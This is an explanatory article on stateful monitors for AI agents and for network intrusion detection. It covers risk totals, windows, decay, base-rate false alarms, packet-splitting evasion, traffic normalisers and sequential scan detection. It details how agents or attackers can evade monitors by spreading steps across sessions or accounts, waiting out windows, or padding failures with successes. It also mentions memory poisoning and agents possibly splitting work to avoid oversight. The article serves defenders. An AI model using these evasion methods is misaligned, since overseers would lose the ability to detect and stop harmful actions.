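# Can AI agents escape stateful monitors by splitting or spacing harmful actions?

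## What a stateful monitor adds up, and when it starts again from zero

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, read files, send email or move money. Companies that deploy agents often also run a monitor, which is a separate program, sometimes a second language model, that reads the agent's inputs and actions and blocks an action or alerts a person when something looks dangerous. An agent's trajectory is its whole sequence of inputs, actions and outputs on a task. A session is one continuous run or conversation, and the agent and the monitor usually start afresh when it ends.

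Many harmful tasks consist of steps that look ordinary one at a time. Programmers routinely read settings files, encode text and upload data to servers, but taking those steps in that order with a file of passwords amounts to theft. Some monitors therefore add up small signs of risk over many steps. An attacker can respond by splitting the task across different sessions or identities, or by spacing out the steps so that the earlier evidence expires before the later evidence arrives. Defenders of computer networks have dealt with versions of both tactics since the 1990s.

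### Judging a step and judging a history

The simplest monitor keeps no record of earlier steps and compares each step's score with a fixed threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines such a monitor as one that raises an alarm at the first step whose safety signal falls below the threshold. A low score means danger in that paper, but in most of the systems below, a high score means a suspicious step. The alarm may halt the output, pass the case to a stronger checker or call in a person. Ten steps that each come close to the threshold without crossing it raise no alarm, because the monitor doesn't add their scores together.

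Repeated attempts expose the same weakness. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a security gateway for coding agents and considers an agent that tries to destroy a credentials file, is refused, and tries again with a reworded command or a different tool. A monitor that judges each call alone may inspect every attempt but have no record that it has already refused the same effect. The gateway keeps a list of the effects it has denied during the session and checks each new call against it.

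That makes it a stateful monitor, because its verdict on the current step depends on what it has kept from earlier ones. Stateful monitors can keep things other than a number. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) stores the session's actions and checks them against seven known attack sequences. Anthropic has a model summarise single interactions and then summarise those summaries, which reveals harms that only show in aggregate, such as click farms. But the most common design keeps a risk total, and four choices define that design.

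The step score comes from hand-written rules, from a trained model, or from a likelihood-ratio test, which asks how much more probable the observation is under attack than under ordinary use. The grouping key settles which scores belong together: those of one session, one account, one network address, or one family of similar requests. A window limits how far back the monitor counts, and decay shrinks the old total as time passes. Finally there is the threshold. With decay, the total after each step is

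total now = *d* × (total before) + (score of this step),

where *d* is 1 if nothing fades and less than 1 if the past counts for less.

Ordinary security software already works this way. Splunk, whose product collects and analyses security logs, offers an alert that fires when the combined scores of events pass 100 over 24 hours. In Splunk's *Isolate threats using risk-based alerting*, a fictional analyst is alerted to a threat only when the scores tied to the same object, such as a user or a server, pass the threshold.

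*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that handle loans and payments. Fixed rules score each tool call the agent proposes, based on the permission it needs, its parameters and its place in the order of calls. If the last five scores add up to more than 1.0, a stronger and more expensive language model reviews the call instead of a cheap one. In the paper's example, a fraudulent invoice passes through five steps that score 0.22 each. The cheap model would approve the payment if it reviewed each step separately, but the sum reaches 1.10 at the fifth step, which triggers a review by the stronger model.

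*FinHarness* also has decay and a latch, which is a rule that stops the decay. For the user's messages, the system keeps the larger of the current turn's score and 0.7 times the previous value. A weak signal of 0.30 drops to 0.21 after one quiet turn, below the 0.25 at which the system attaches a warning. If the user has cited a phantom approval code, or shown one of two other signs that Jia and colleagues treat as structural, the factor becomes 1 and the value no longer fades during the session, however long the user waits. The value does not carry over to a new session.

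### Ten steps against a threshold of 1.0

Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, each with a step score of 0.2, and a stateful monitor raises an alarm when its total reaches 1.0. A monitor that judged each step alone against the same threshold would never raise an alarm, because each score is well below 1.0. If all ten steps fall in one session and no score fades, the stateful monitor's total reaches 1.0 at the fifth step, halfway through the task.

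If the agent spreads the same ten steps over five sessions, two in each, a monitor that groups by session starts each session at zero and reaches only 0.4. It raises no alarm, although the agent has completed the same task and the scores still sum to 2.0. If the operator groups by account instead, the total is 0.4 after the first session and 0.8 after the second, and the monitor raises the alarm at the first step of the third. This is the fifth step overall, the same step that triggered the alarm before.

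If a monitor groups sessions by account, its total carries over from one session to the next, but not from one account to another. If an agent spreads the five sessions over five accounts, each account's total is 0.4. To combine those totals, the operator has to link the accounts through something they share, such as a network address, a payment method or similarities between their requests.

The remaining boundary is time. If one account runs all five sessions more than a day apart and the window is 24 hours, the total never exceeds 0.4. If the total decays instead, the evidence is lost more gradually. With a total that halves between sessions, the successive peaks are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775, and the peaks would level off below 0.8 even if the task went on for a year. Any constant rate of decay puts a ceiling like this on the total from equal, evenly spaced steps.

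If a monitor groups steps by account, or by something wider still, and never lets scores expire, the scores of harmless steps add up too. At an average of 0.02 per step, an honest user reaches 1.0 after fifty steps, which a busy agent can take in an afternoon. Windows and decay exist largely to prevent this. A longer record also does not always help a monitor that reads the record instead of summing scores. The benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes cases in which no session looks harmful alone, but also cases in which a judge catches a bad session when it reads that session by itself and misses it in the full log.

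### Who divides the task

A stateful monitor adds up split actions the same way no matter who split them. The evidence needed to show who split them, and whether they meant to escape a monitor, differs from case to case.

A person may split a harmful task among several agents so that each piece looks innocent. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a single operator who used a coding agent against at least seventeen organisations. In such cases, the agent may not know the overall plan, and its reasoning in any one session may show no harmful intent. Investigators have to look for evidence about the person in account and payment records, the timing of sessions, and targets that recur across them.

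A program may also hand out the subtasks. Developers build such programs for speed, and because a model can only process so much text at once. Wang and colleagues mention one that coordinates over a hundred specialised agents to find software vulnerabilities. Splitting is normal engineering here, so it isn't by itself a sign of evasion. The relevant evidence is the program's code, its log of which agent received which subtask, and the reasons for dividing the work that way.

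It is hardest to establish that an agent split its work on its own initiative to avoid a monitor. An agent may carry a task into a new session because the old one ran out of room, so logs of its actions are not enough to establish its motive. Researchers would need its written reasoning, or an experiment that compares its behaviour with and without the monitor. After Claude agents got into live systems, Anthropic examined reward hacking, in which a model learns to game the measure that its training rewards. The company cautioned that this was not a confirmed cause of the incidents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

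### Why most alarms can be false

Two rates describe how well a monitor works: recall, the share of attacks it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless activity it flags. A monitor can easily score perfectly on one while doing badly on the other, as Yang's comparison on 300 test actions illustrates. A list of fifty forbidden text patterns flagged none of the safe actions but missed 88.4% of the dangerous ones. A general-purpose guardrail designed for chatbots missed no dangerous actions but flagged 96.2% of the safe ones. *AgentTrust*'s own rules missed 5.4% of the dangerous actions and flagged 2.3% of the safe ones. Adding a language model as a second opinion cut the misses to 0.8% but raised the false positives to 9.0%.

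Neither rate tells an operator what share of the alarms will be correct. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all activity that is an attack. Suppose 100 sessions in 10,000 are attacks, and a monitor has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 98 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless sessions, which is 495. Of its 593 alarms, about one in six is real. In general,

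share of alarms that are correct = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Memory poisoning is a real example of an attack designed to cross a session boundary. Someone hides an instruction in a document, the agent saves it to long-term memory, and in a later session the agent retrieves it and acts on it, for example by emailing confidential material to the attacker. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested for one pattern in the later session's trajectory, a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. Where the instruction was available only through a logged memory lookup, all 289 successful attacks in the main comparison showed this pattern.

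Unfortunately, so does an assistant that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team. Over 4,160 harmless sessions with thirteen models, the detector flagged 24.7% when the task left it to the agent whether to consult memory and 57.6% when the task required it. Leong then worked out the share of correct alarms at a recall of 98%:

| False-positive rate | 0.1% of sessions are attacks | 1% are attacks | 5% are attacks |
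|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 16.5% | 50.8% |
| 24.7% | 0.4% | 3.85% | 17.3% |

The bottom row shows the detector at its best. With one attack per hundred sessions, 3.85% of its alarms are correct, or about 25 false alarms for each true one. Even a false-positive rate of 1%, shown in the top row, makes half the alarms false. Much legitimate work requires the same pattern as the attack. Leong had earlier recommended the signature as a first filter, followed by a check on whether the message goes outside the organisation, but has withdrawn that advice because the two tests together flagged 58 of 129 legitimate messages to outside recipients.

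This point is old in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion record but also flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He expected staff to learn to ignore such a system, and noted that burglars are advised to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the warning still holds.

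These rates also need a unit, because a rate per step can't be compared directly with a rate per session. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps will flag roughly 40% of harmless fifty-step sessions if its errors are independent. Low rates per trajectory do seem attainable for serious alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than one per ten thousand trajectories. Many of these came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversations triggered alerts at the highest level. Recall is harder to know. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but both may have missed others.

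Adding up evidence is partly a response to the base-rate problem, which is that when attackers are rare, one signal is weak evidence against a user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Several signals from the same source should be stronger evidence, so *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses a session-level score alongside single-turn filters.

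How much a running total helps depends on whether harmless work adds to it more slowly than attacks do, and in *FinHarness* it did not. The system sent 20.3% of harmless steps and 19.8% of attack steps to the stronger judge, which Jia and colleagues explain by saying that the total followed the riskiness of the tools in use. The attack success rate fell from 38.3% without the system to 15.0% with it, while approvals of legitimate requests barely changed (41.1% to 39.3%). But using a strong judge on every step, without the system's rules and totals, brought the attack success rate down to 17.8%, and the difference between the two results could be chance. The running total clearly reduced use of the strong judge, to 138 calls from 646 when the same system always used it, but the always-strong version let only 8.4% of attacks through. The tests did not include an attacker who knew the window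 and the threshold.

The published tests of *AgentTrust* cannot show whether tracking a session's history helps. When Yang switched off the session tracker, accuracy did not change on either of two benchmarks. The test program cleared the session between scenarios, so the tracker never had a history to use.

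## Network intrusion detection after 1998: putting split traffic back together

Computers send data across a network in packets, small blocks that each carry an address and a piece of the content. Most of the relevant traffic uses TCP, a protocol that opens a connection between two machines, numbers the bytes each side sends, and has the receiver acknowledge what has arrived. Packets can go missing, arrive twice or arrive out of order, and routers may cut a large one into fragments. The receiving machine uses the numbering to put the pieces back together before it hands the data to a program, a process called reassembly.

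A network intrusion detection system reads copies of packets as they pass. Most commercial products of the late 1990s searched them for signatures, patterns known from earlier attacks. If the text of an attack is split across two packets, a monitor that searches each packet separately finds only part of the signature in each and raises no alarm. An attacker can split the text deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, since networks split harmless data the same way. The monitor therefore has to reassemble the data itself, which makes it stateful. It groups packets by connection and stores the text received so far instead of a risk total.

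### Two readings of the same packets

Reassembly can go wrong even if the monitor captures every packet. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that a monitor may accept data that the target machine rejects, or reject data that the target accepts, so the two reconstruct different data from the same traffic. An attacker who exploits this difference can deliver an attack to the target while the monitor assembles something harmless or meaningless.

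They gave two underlying reasons. The first is that packets don't contain enough information for a monitor to determine how the machines it protects will treat them. The monitor sits at a different point on the network, so it has to predict what each machine will do with each packet. Operating systems differ in which faulty packets they reject and how they resolve conflicts between packets. Even a monitor with a list of every operating system on the site would sometimes predict wrongly, because a machine that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and the monitor can't easily detect this.

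The second reason is that a passive monitor "fails open". It only reads copies of the traffic, so if it crashes or falls behind, the traffic continues and an attack can continue with it. A good firewall that crashes cuts the network off, which leaves it protected.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four products, RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR), by sending the text of a well-known attack on web servers to a target machine. Over 27 tests, they varied how the text travelled. The target printed whatever it received, so they could compare each monitor's alarms with what had actually arrived. All four products recognised the attack when it arrived normally, but none did in any test that used fragmented packets. Each product also had other serious faults. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade all four.

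The comparison was rougher than that result may suggest. The testers could reach NetRanger only on another organisation's network, and had to leave out many of the tests. NFR was a general monitoring engine on which customers could build a detection system. The testers also warned against ranking the products by the number of failed tests, since a single bug could cause a group of failures.

NFR's failure is the most instructive for stateful monitors. A separate check confirmed that NFR could reassemble fragments, but its pattern matching did not work on a connection whose packets had arrived in fragments, so it missed the attack even though it had received every fragment.

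One partial remedy is to raise an alarm whenever traffic looks abnormal, even if the monitor can't reconstruct its meaning. Ptacek and Newsham thought this better than nothing, but noted that staff learn very little from such an alarm. The approach also suffers from the base-rate problem, because real networks carry a lot of strange, harmless traffic. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a monitor that recognised more than 70 kinds of unusual behaviour logged several thousand anomalies on a typical day, even after suppressing duplicates.

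### Bro and the question of when to forget

That monitor was Bro, designed by Vern Paxson, who had independently found several of the same weaknesses. *Bro* (1999) explains that he assumed from the start that attackers would have the program's source code and would attack the monitor itself. The laboratory's several thousand computers shared a single 100-megabit link to the Internet. On a typical day they made about 1.2 million connections and transferred 40 gigabytes.

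Bro's event engine checks and reassembles packets, then turns them into events, such as a new connection or a failed login. Scripts written by each site decide how to respond, and can store information for handling later events, for instance to detect scans. Separating the scripts from the engine saves computing time because the scripts handle far fewer items. It also helps with secrecy, since an attacker who can read the engine's code still can't read the site's own scripts.

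Bro has to keep a copy of recent data to compare with anything the sender retransmits. A working TCP program always resends the same bytes, so a mismatch points to a fault, corrupted data or an attack. But some connections carry too much data for Bro to keep it all until they close. Paxson's solution assumes that the attacker controls at most one end of the connection.

Suppose data flows from machine A to machine B. If the attacker controls A, then B is honest and won't accept another version of data it has already acknowledged. If the attacker controls B, then A is honest and won't send a second version. Bro can therefore safely delete data once B has acknowledged it, without knowing which machine the attacker controls. Because deletion depends on B's acknowledgement instead of a clock, an attacker can't make that evidence expire merely by waiting.

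Comparing old and new data produced false alarms, and when Bro did find two versions, it often couldn't determine which one the target had used. For some ambiguities, Paxson had Bro follow both readings at once, a technique he called bifurcating analysis. Bro did this with usernames, for example, because systems differed in which key deletes a character. The method works if there are only a few possible readings. If every ambiguous packet doubles the number, twenty packets produce more than a million readings.

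Staff also restarted Bro at regular intervals, partly to free memory taken up by long-inactive connections, and Bro lost all its stored state each time. If it had been recording a suspicious machine closely, the new copy of the program started without that information. Paxson listed this as a defect to fix. The laboratory did keep its traffic logs indefinitely, and staff used them to investigate break-ins that had begun weeks or months before anyone noticed. They could also search the archive for a newly identified attacker's address to find other machines it had attacked. The logs didn't prevent the earlier attacks, but keeping them took far fewer resources than keeping live state.

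A crash was less damaging for Bro than for an ordinary passive monitor. If Bro got stuck on a packet, a watchdog timer shut it down, and a script then started a simple program that recorded the same traffic. While Bro was down, an intruder might avoid a live alarm but would usually still appear in the recording, except during the short gap before the recorder started.

### Rewriting the traffic before the monitor reads it

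Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the ambiguity with a traffic normaliser, a device that incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the monitor or the target. The normaliser discards packets that break the rules of the protocol, joins fragments, and overwrites fields that machines might interpret differently. If a sender transmits two conflicting versions of the same data, it replaces the second with the first, so the monitor and the target receive the same version.

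To find the ambiguities, the designers went through the packet headers field by field and considered how different machines might interpret each possible value. They listed 73 corrections and built 54 of them into a prototype called *norm*. They included corrections for which they knew of no attack, because an attacker cannot vary a field that has only one permitted value.

Handley and colleagues ran their main speed test on a computer that cost less than $1,000, using 100,000 packets captured from the Berkeley laboratory's Internet link. *Norm* made 112,308 corrections to this ordinary traffic, nearly all of them simple changes to header fields. The researchers then made the traffic harder to process, first by duplicating every TCP packet and then by cutting most packets into tiny fragments and shuffling them.

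| Traffic | Packets put out per second | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Copied without any checks | 727,270 | 2,856 |
| Ordinary traffic, all checks on | 101,000 | 397 |
| Every TCP packet duplicated | 60,220 | 236 |
| Fragments shuffled over short stretches | 9,989 | 39 |
| Fragments shuffled over long stretches | 4,829 | 19 |

The checks cut the normaliser's speed to about a seventh of that of plain copying, which was still enough for a 100-megabit link in both directions. When traffic was designed to be difficult, with the worst of the shuffled fragments, output fell to about a twentieth of the ordinary rate. The designers accepted that a normaliser under such an attack might have to drop some fragmented packets. All the figures come from tests that moved packets within the computer's memory, so they leave out the work of receiving and sending them over a network. The tests checked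 the corrections and the speed, but not how many more attacks a monitor would catch behind the normaliser.

Comparing repeated data was still a problem seven years later. In *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*, Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008) wrote that reliably detecting conflicting retransmissions was particularly challenging.

Normalisation also causes problems for legitimate users. One correction breaks traceroute, a common tool for finding the route that packets take. Another removes an option that fast, long-distance connections need for good performance. Handley and colleagues therefore left most corrections optional and expected each site to weigh them against its own needs.

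Some ambiguities remain whatever a site chooses. The meaning of one TCP feature depends on a setting in the receiving program, and a normaliser can't read that setting. The normaliser cleans incoming traffic before it reaches the monitor, but traffic from a compromised machine inside the site reaches the monitor first. To guard against attacks from inside as well, a site needs a second normaliser on the other side of the monitor, or one device that both normalises and monitors traffic.

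### Matching the monitor to the target

A site can also leave the traffic unchanged and give the monitor a description of each machine behind it. Handley and colleagues doubted that this was practical, because someone would have to catalogue the whole network and the monitor would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application in use.

Active mapping, a method published in 2003, made the monitor's task easier by probing the machines on a site in advance. It records how each machine handles TCP and the lower-level Internet Protocol, and stores the results as profiles, along with the layout of the network. When a packet could have two meanings, the monitor looks up the profile of the destination machine. The method adds little work while the monitor runs, and it avoids the side effects of normalisation because it doesn't rewrite traffic. But a profile goes out of date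 when someone replaces or reconfigures the machine, and it can't show whether the machine is currently out of memory.

Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, adopted rules of this kind. Its Stream5 component was "target-based", meaning an administrator could set it to reassemble traffic the way a particular kind of machine would. TaoSecurity's *Snort Report 9 Posted* (2007) warned that this depends on correct configuration, and that without it a customer's copy of Snort might run but not do its job properly. Snort's *README.stream5* describes the successor to Stream5 as target-based too, and says that it tracks sessions under both TCP and the simpler protocol UDP. Bro, which its developers renamed Zeek in 2018, is also still in use.

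Outsiders could not easily tell how well commercial systems resisted evasion. Ptacek and Newsham had called for independent tests in 1998. In December 2007, a post to the IDS mailing list reported that some product tests included evasion, but that the tests were proprietary, so their results were hard to interpret. The post also described an approach that Handley and colleagues had not listed, in which the target machine works with the monitor in real time and reports what it received.

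This fourth approach addresses the cause most directly. A monitor records the traffic that passes it, but the harm depends on what the target does with that traffic. If the target interprets the traffic differently than the monitor does, a longer history won't correct the monitor's verdict, because it will only add more of the wrong interpretation. The monitor needs either traffic that can be interpreted in only one way or information from the target.

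Monitors for AI agents can have the same problem. If a monitor reads an agent's commands as text and interprets one differently from the computer that runs it, even a complete record of the session will contain that mistake. *ClawSentry*'s list of denied effects reduces the problem, but only if the gateway predicts each effect correctly.

### What it costs to remember every connection

A network monitor has to track the connections of every machine it watches, while each machine tracks only its own, so the monitor tends to run out of memory first. It can't rely on connections ending to free that memory, because TCP allows an idle connection to stay open indefinitely.

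Ptacek and Newsham described the resulting dilemma. If the monitor never discards silent connections, an attacker can fill its memory by opening meaningless ones. If it discards them after a set period, an attacker can wait that long between packets, and the monitor will have lost the earlier evidence each time a new packet arrives. They reported that this original form of spacing was already called the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which Robert Redford gets past an alarm system in a similar way.

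The two sides of the dilemma also work together. When memory runs short, a monitor has to evict some records early, and a flood of new connections can force out an old one long before its timeout. The relation is

records held = (new connections per second) × (seconds the monitor keeps each one).

Berkeley's 1.2 million connections a day come to about 14 per second. At that rate, a monitor with room for a million records could keep each one for about 20 hours. If someone opened 10,000 connections per second, the same memory would fill in 100 seconds, and the real window would be less than two minutes even if the administrator had set the timeout to an hour. Any stateful monitor with fixed storage can maintain its configured window only while the load stays within what its designers planned for.

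A monitor could also delete a record when it sees the message that closes a connection. That works well for an orderly close, which both machines confirm. But TCP also lets one machine end a connection abruptly, with a message the other doesn't confirm. If the monitor deletes its record after such a message and the connection is still open, it loses track of everything that follows. But many harmless connections end this way, so a monitor that ignores these messages fills up with records of dead connections.

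Handley and colleagues dealt with this by having the normaliser send the receiving machine a harmless test packet after forwarding an abrupt close. The machine's reply shows whether it still has the connection open, and the normaliser keeps its record until a reply shows that the connection is closed.

The same idea helps the normaliser recover after a restart, which an attacker can count on by keeping a connection open long enough. When the normaliser receives a packet from outside for a connection it has no record of, it removes the content, forwards the rest as a test packet, and stores nothing. If the connection is real, the inside machine answers, and the normaliser then creates a record. The sender's TCP program will transmit the missing content again, so the user loses very little. If the connection is fake, the normaliser has used no memory on it. In effect, the inside machine's records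 serve as a backup. The recovery is incomplete because the two machines agree on one setting only when they first connect, and the normaliser has no fully reliable way to work it out afterwards.

To handle floods, Handley and colleagues made the normaliser's rules depend on how much memory was in use. In normal conditions, it creates whatever records it needs. Under attack, it creates a record for a connection only after a machine inside the site has responded, so an outsider can't fill the memory with connections that no machine has answered. If memory still runs short, it drops connections that are making no progress. Packet fragments get a fixed amount of memory, and the normaliser discards the oldest first when it fills up. Genuine fragments of one packet usually arrive close together, so only a very fast flood would push them out before the packet is complete.

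These rules work better for a normaliser than for a passive monitor, because the normaliser is in the path of the traffic. If it has to stop tracking a connection, it can block that connection so that an attack doesn't get through unobserved. But an attacker may then be able to make it cut off legitimate users. Whoever runs the system has to decide whether it is worse to miss attacks or to block legitimate users.

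Faster networks made split traffic harder to reassemble. Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi wrote in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* (2006) that industry standards required a system to keep state for a million connections, and that the memory and processing needed for reassembly and normalisation were an obstacle above 10 gigabits per second. They looked for a way to detect evasion without full reassembly.

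Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005), in *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries*, kept reassembly and designed a hardware version to withstand deliberate attack. They derived "Zombie equations" to calculate how many compromised machines an attacker would need to cause more than an acceptable amount of damage to legitimate connections, for a given configuration of the system.

The number of machines an attacker needs is a sensible unit. Suppose a monitor has 500 megabytes for unfinished data and allows each outside address at most one megabyte. A single machine that uses its own address can then fill only 0.2% of the memory, however much it sends, so an attacker needs 500 machines to fill all of it. If the operator doubles the memory or halves the allowance, the attacker needs 1,000. But a smaller allowance also affects honest users with poor connections, who need more of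 the monitor's memory because their packets arrive late and out of order. The limit protects the monitor only as long as addresses are hard to obtain. An attacker who already controls thousands of machines can fill the memory while staying under the allowance on each.

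## Detecting slow and distributed port scans and password guessing

In a port scan, an intruder looking for a vulnerable machine tries to connect to many of a site's addresses to see which ones answer. Any single attempt could be an honest mistake, so a monitor has to add up attempts before it can detect a scan. Password guessing poses the same problem, because honest users also mistype their passwords. Attackers have responded to such monitors by spacing out their attempts and dividing them among many machines.

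### Counting within a fixed time

The earliest published scan detector, part of the 1990 Network Security Monitor, flagged any address that connected to more than 15 different machines within a set time. In 2004, Jung, Paxson and colleagues pointed out in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that an attacker who knows the length of the time window can escape this kind of rule by scanning more slowly. The rule can also flag harmless sources that contact many machines, such as proxies, which relay traffic for many users, and the crawlers that collect pages for search engines.

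Snort's scan detector at that time had a default limit of five addresses in 60 seconds. A source that stayed just below that rate could try several thousand addresses in a day. An administrator could lower the limit or lengthen the window, but either change would also flag more harmless sources.

According to *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026), Zeek's default policy still treats a source as a scanner if it tries at least 25 addresses on the same port within five minutes. Modern scanners spread their attempts over the whole Internet, so a small network receives fewer of them in the same period than a large one. The researchers therefore set a separate limit for each network they studied, after trying values from 2 to 100 addresses for the most common type of scan.

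### A test that ignores elapsed time

Jung and colleagues started from the fact that scanners have to guess which machines exist and what services they offer, so most of their connection attempts fail, while most of a legitimate user's succeed. In connection logs from two research laboratories, the remote machines that nobody had identified as attackers split sharply into those whose attempts nearly all succeeded and those whose attempts nearly all failed. The number of addresses a machine had tried was a much poorer guide to whether it was a scanner, because scanners worked at very different speeds.

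The resulting algorithm, Threshold Random Walk, is a sequential likelihood-ratio test. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such tests in the 1940s for situations where evidence arrives one piece at a time and an early decision is valuable. For each remote source, the monitor stores a list of the local addresses that the source has tried, and a ratio that starts at 1. When the source tries a new local address, the monitor checks whether the connection succeeded and multiplies the ratio by

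(probability of this outcome for a scanner) / (probability of this outcome for a harmless source).

Further attempts on the same address don't count. If the ratio reaches an upper threshold, the monitor flags the source as a scanner. If it falls to a lower threshold, the monitor classes the source as harmless. While the ratio is between the two, the monitor waits for the next attempt.

Jung and colleagues assumed that harmless sources connect successfully 80% of the time and scanners 20% of the time. A failed connection then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a successful one multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. They wanted to catch at least 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of harmless sources, which gives an upper threshold of 0.99/0.01 = 99 and a lower one of 0.01/0.99 = 1/99.

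If a source's first attempts all fail, the ratio rises to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, so the monitor flags the source at the fourth failure. Each success cancels one failure. With these settings, the monitor flags a source once it has four more failures than successes, and clears it once it has four more successes than failures.

The thresholds limit the error rates. The monitor raises an alarm only for sequences of outcomes that are at least 99 times as likely from a scanner as from a harmless source, so it is at least 99 times as likely to flag a scanner as a harmless source. The chance of flagging a scanner can't exceed 1, so the chance of flagging a harmless source can't exceed 1/99, or about 1.01%. The same reasoning at the lower threshold limits the share of missed scanners to about 1.01%. Both limits assume that the success rates are right, that the attempts are independent, and that the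 source makes enough attempts for the monitor to decide.

This calculation does not include elapsed time. Four failures in a row bring the ratio to 256 whether they take four seconds or four weeks, so slowing down does not by itself help a scanner as long as the monitor keeps the scanner's record. How long the monitor can keep that record depends on its memory, as with any monitor that tracks connections.

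The test closely resembles the running totals used for AI agents. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each failure adds 1.39, each success subtracts 1.39, and the alarm threshold is 4.60. The important difference is that a step's score can be negative, so ordinary successful work lowers the total. The monitor can therefore keep old evidence without needing a window or decay to avoid flagging busy honest users.

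The test needs more attempts when the two groups' success rates are closer. By Wald's approximation, a scanner that succeeds 20% of the time would make 5.4 attempts on average before the monitor decided. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time, the average would rise to 11.8.

An attacker can also use negative scores to lower the total. Jung and colleagues wrote that evasion was "not so difficult" for someone who already knew of working servers at the site, because successful connections to those servers would offset the failures. They suggested giving less weight to successes that don't fit the way legitimate users combine addresses, but left that for later work. Their simulation also stopped examining a source once it reached a verdict, so a cleared source was not checked again that day.

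*Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models* (Jung, 2006) later added a test based on how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. It was meant to catch fast-spreading worms that choose their targets in advance, since their connections may not fail very often. Unlike the original test, it depends on speed, so it helps against fast attacks that the original would miss but does little against slow ones.

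### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues replayed one day of connection logs from each of two sites. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had about 6,000 machines across about 132,000 addresses and received 15.6 million connections. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) had about 200 machines on 512 addresses and received 161,000 connections. They compared their test with Snort's default rule and with Bro, which both sites had set to flag a source after 20 addresses. They included only sources that tried at least four addresses, and excluded known worms and traffic to ports that the sites' firewalls blocked.

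| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley: likely scanners flagged, of 813 | 780 | 121 | 91 |
| Berkeley: harmless sources flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Berkeley: average addresses tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| ICSI: likely scanners flagged, of 243 | 241 | 7 | 7 |
| ICSI: harmless sources flagged, of 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICSI: average addresses tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 36.9 | 6.0 |

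The recall figures overstate how well the new test works. Nobody had an independent list of scanners, so the researchers counted a source as a likely scanner if Bro had flagged it or if its connections had failed at more than 80% of the addresses it tried. The test looks for the same pattern of failures, and Jung and colleagues called their argument "nearly circular". The speed comparison is more convincing because Bro had independently flagged 121 of the Berkeley scanners. Threshold Random Walk caught all 121 after an average of four addresses instead of 21, while Snort's fixed window caught only 63.

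At Berkeley, the detector flagged 30 of 2,811 harmless sources, a false-positive rate of 1.1%, which was close to the limit the researchers had set. About 96% of the alarms were correct, partly because more than a fifth of the sources in the comparison were likely scanners. Nearly all the false alarms came from web crawlers and proxies. Crawlers do scan the site, and a proxy may carry both harmless and hostile traffic, so the researchers suggested a higher threshold for such sources or a temporary block.

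Some slow attackers still escaped detection. Among web worms that had tried at least four addresses, five of 32 at Berkeley and six of 51 at ICSI had made too few attempts to be classified by the end of the day. The monitor might have caught them with longer logs, but each log covered only 24 hours. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that attackers can't avoid detection by spreading a scan over hours. For scans spread over weeks, that claim depends on the mathematics and on the monitor's ability to keep its records that long.

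Higher recall also meant many more scanners to block. With worms and traffic to blocked ports included, the test flagged nearly 14,000 sources at Berkeley in one day, compared with 122 for Bro. The laboratory blocked scanners automatically and considered this very useful, because when blocking failed, an attacker typically compromised a machine within a few hours instead of days or weeks. But the blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day, so someone would have had to decide which scanners to block.

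Harmless connections also fail when a service has moved or shut down. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, found that false positives grew in proportion to how often services came and went. They used active mapping to track which services a site offers, so that the monitor can recognise harmless failures. This removed 29% of the false positives in one dataset and 77% in another.

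### When the attempts come from many addresses

Threshold Random Walk treats each network address as one identity, and Jung and colleagues excluded distributed scans from their work. In their Berkeley data, they classed 54,921 remote machines as suspect because connections to more than 80% of the addresses they tried had failed. Only 692 of those machines had tried four or more addresses, the minimum the test needs to reach a verdict. Many of the rest may have been harmless machines with a single failed connection. But if some were sharing one large scan, each could have finished its part without reaching that minimum, however long the monitor kept its records.

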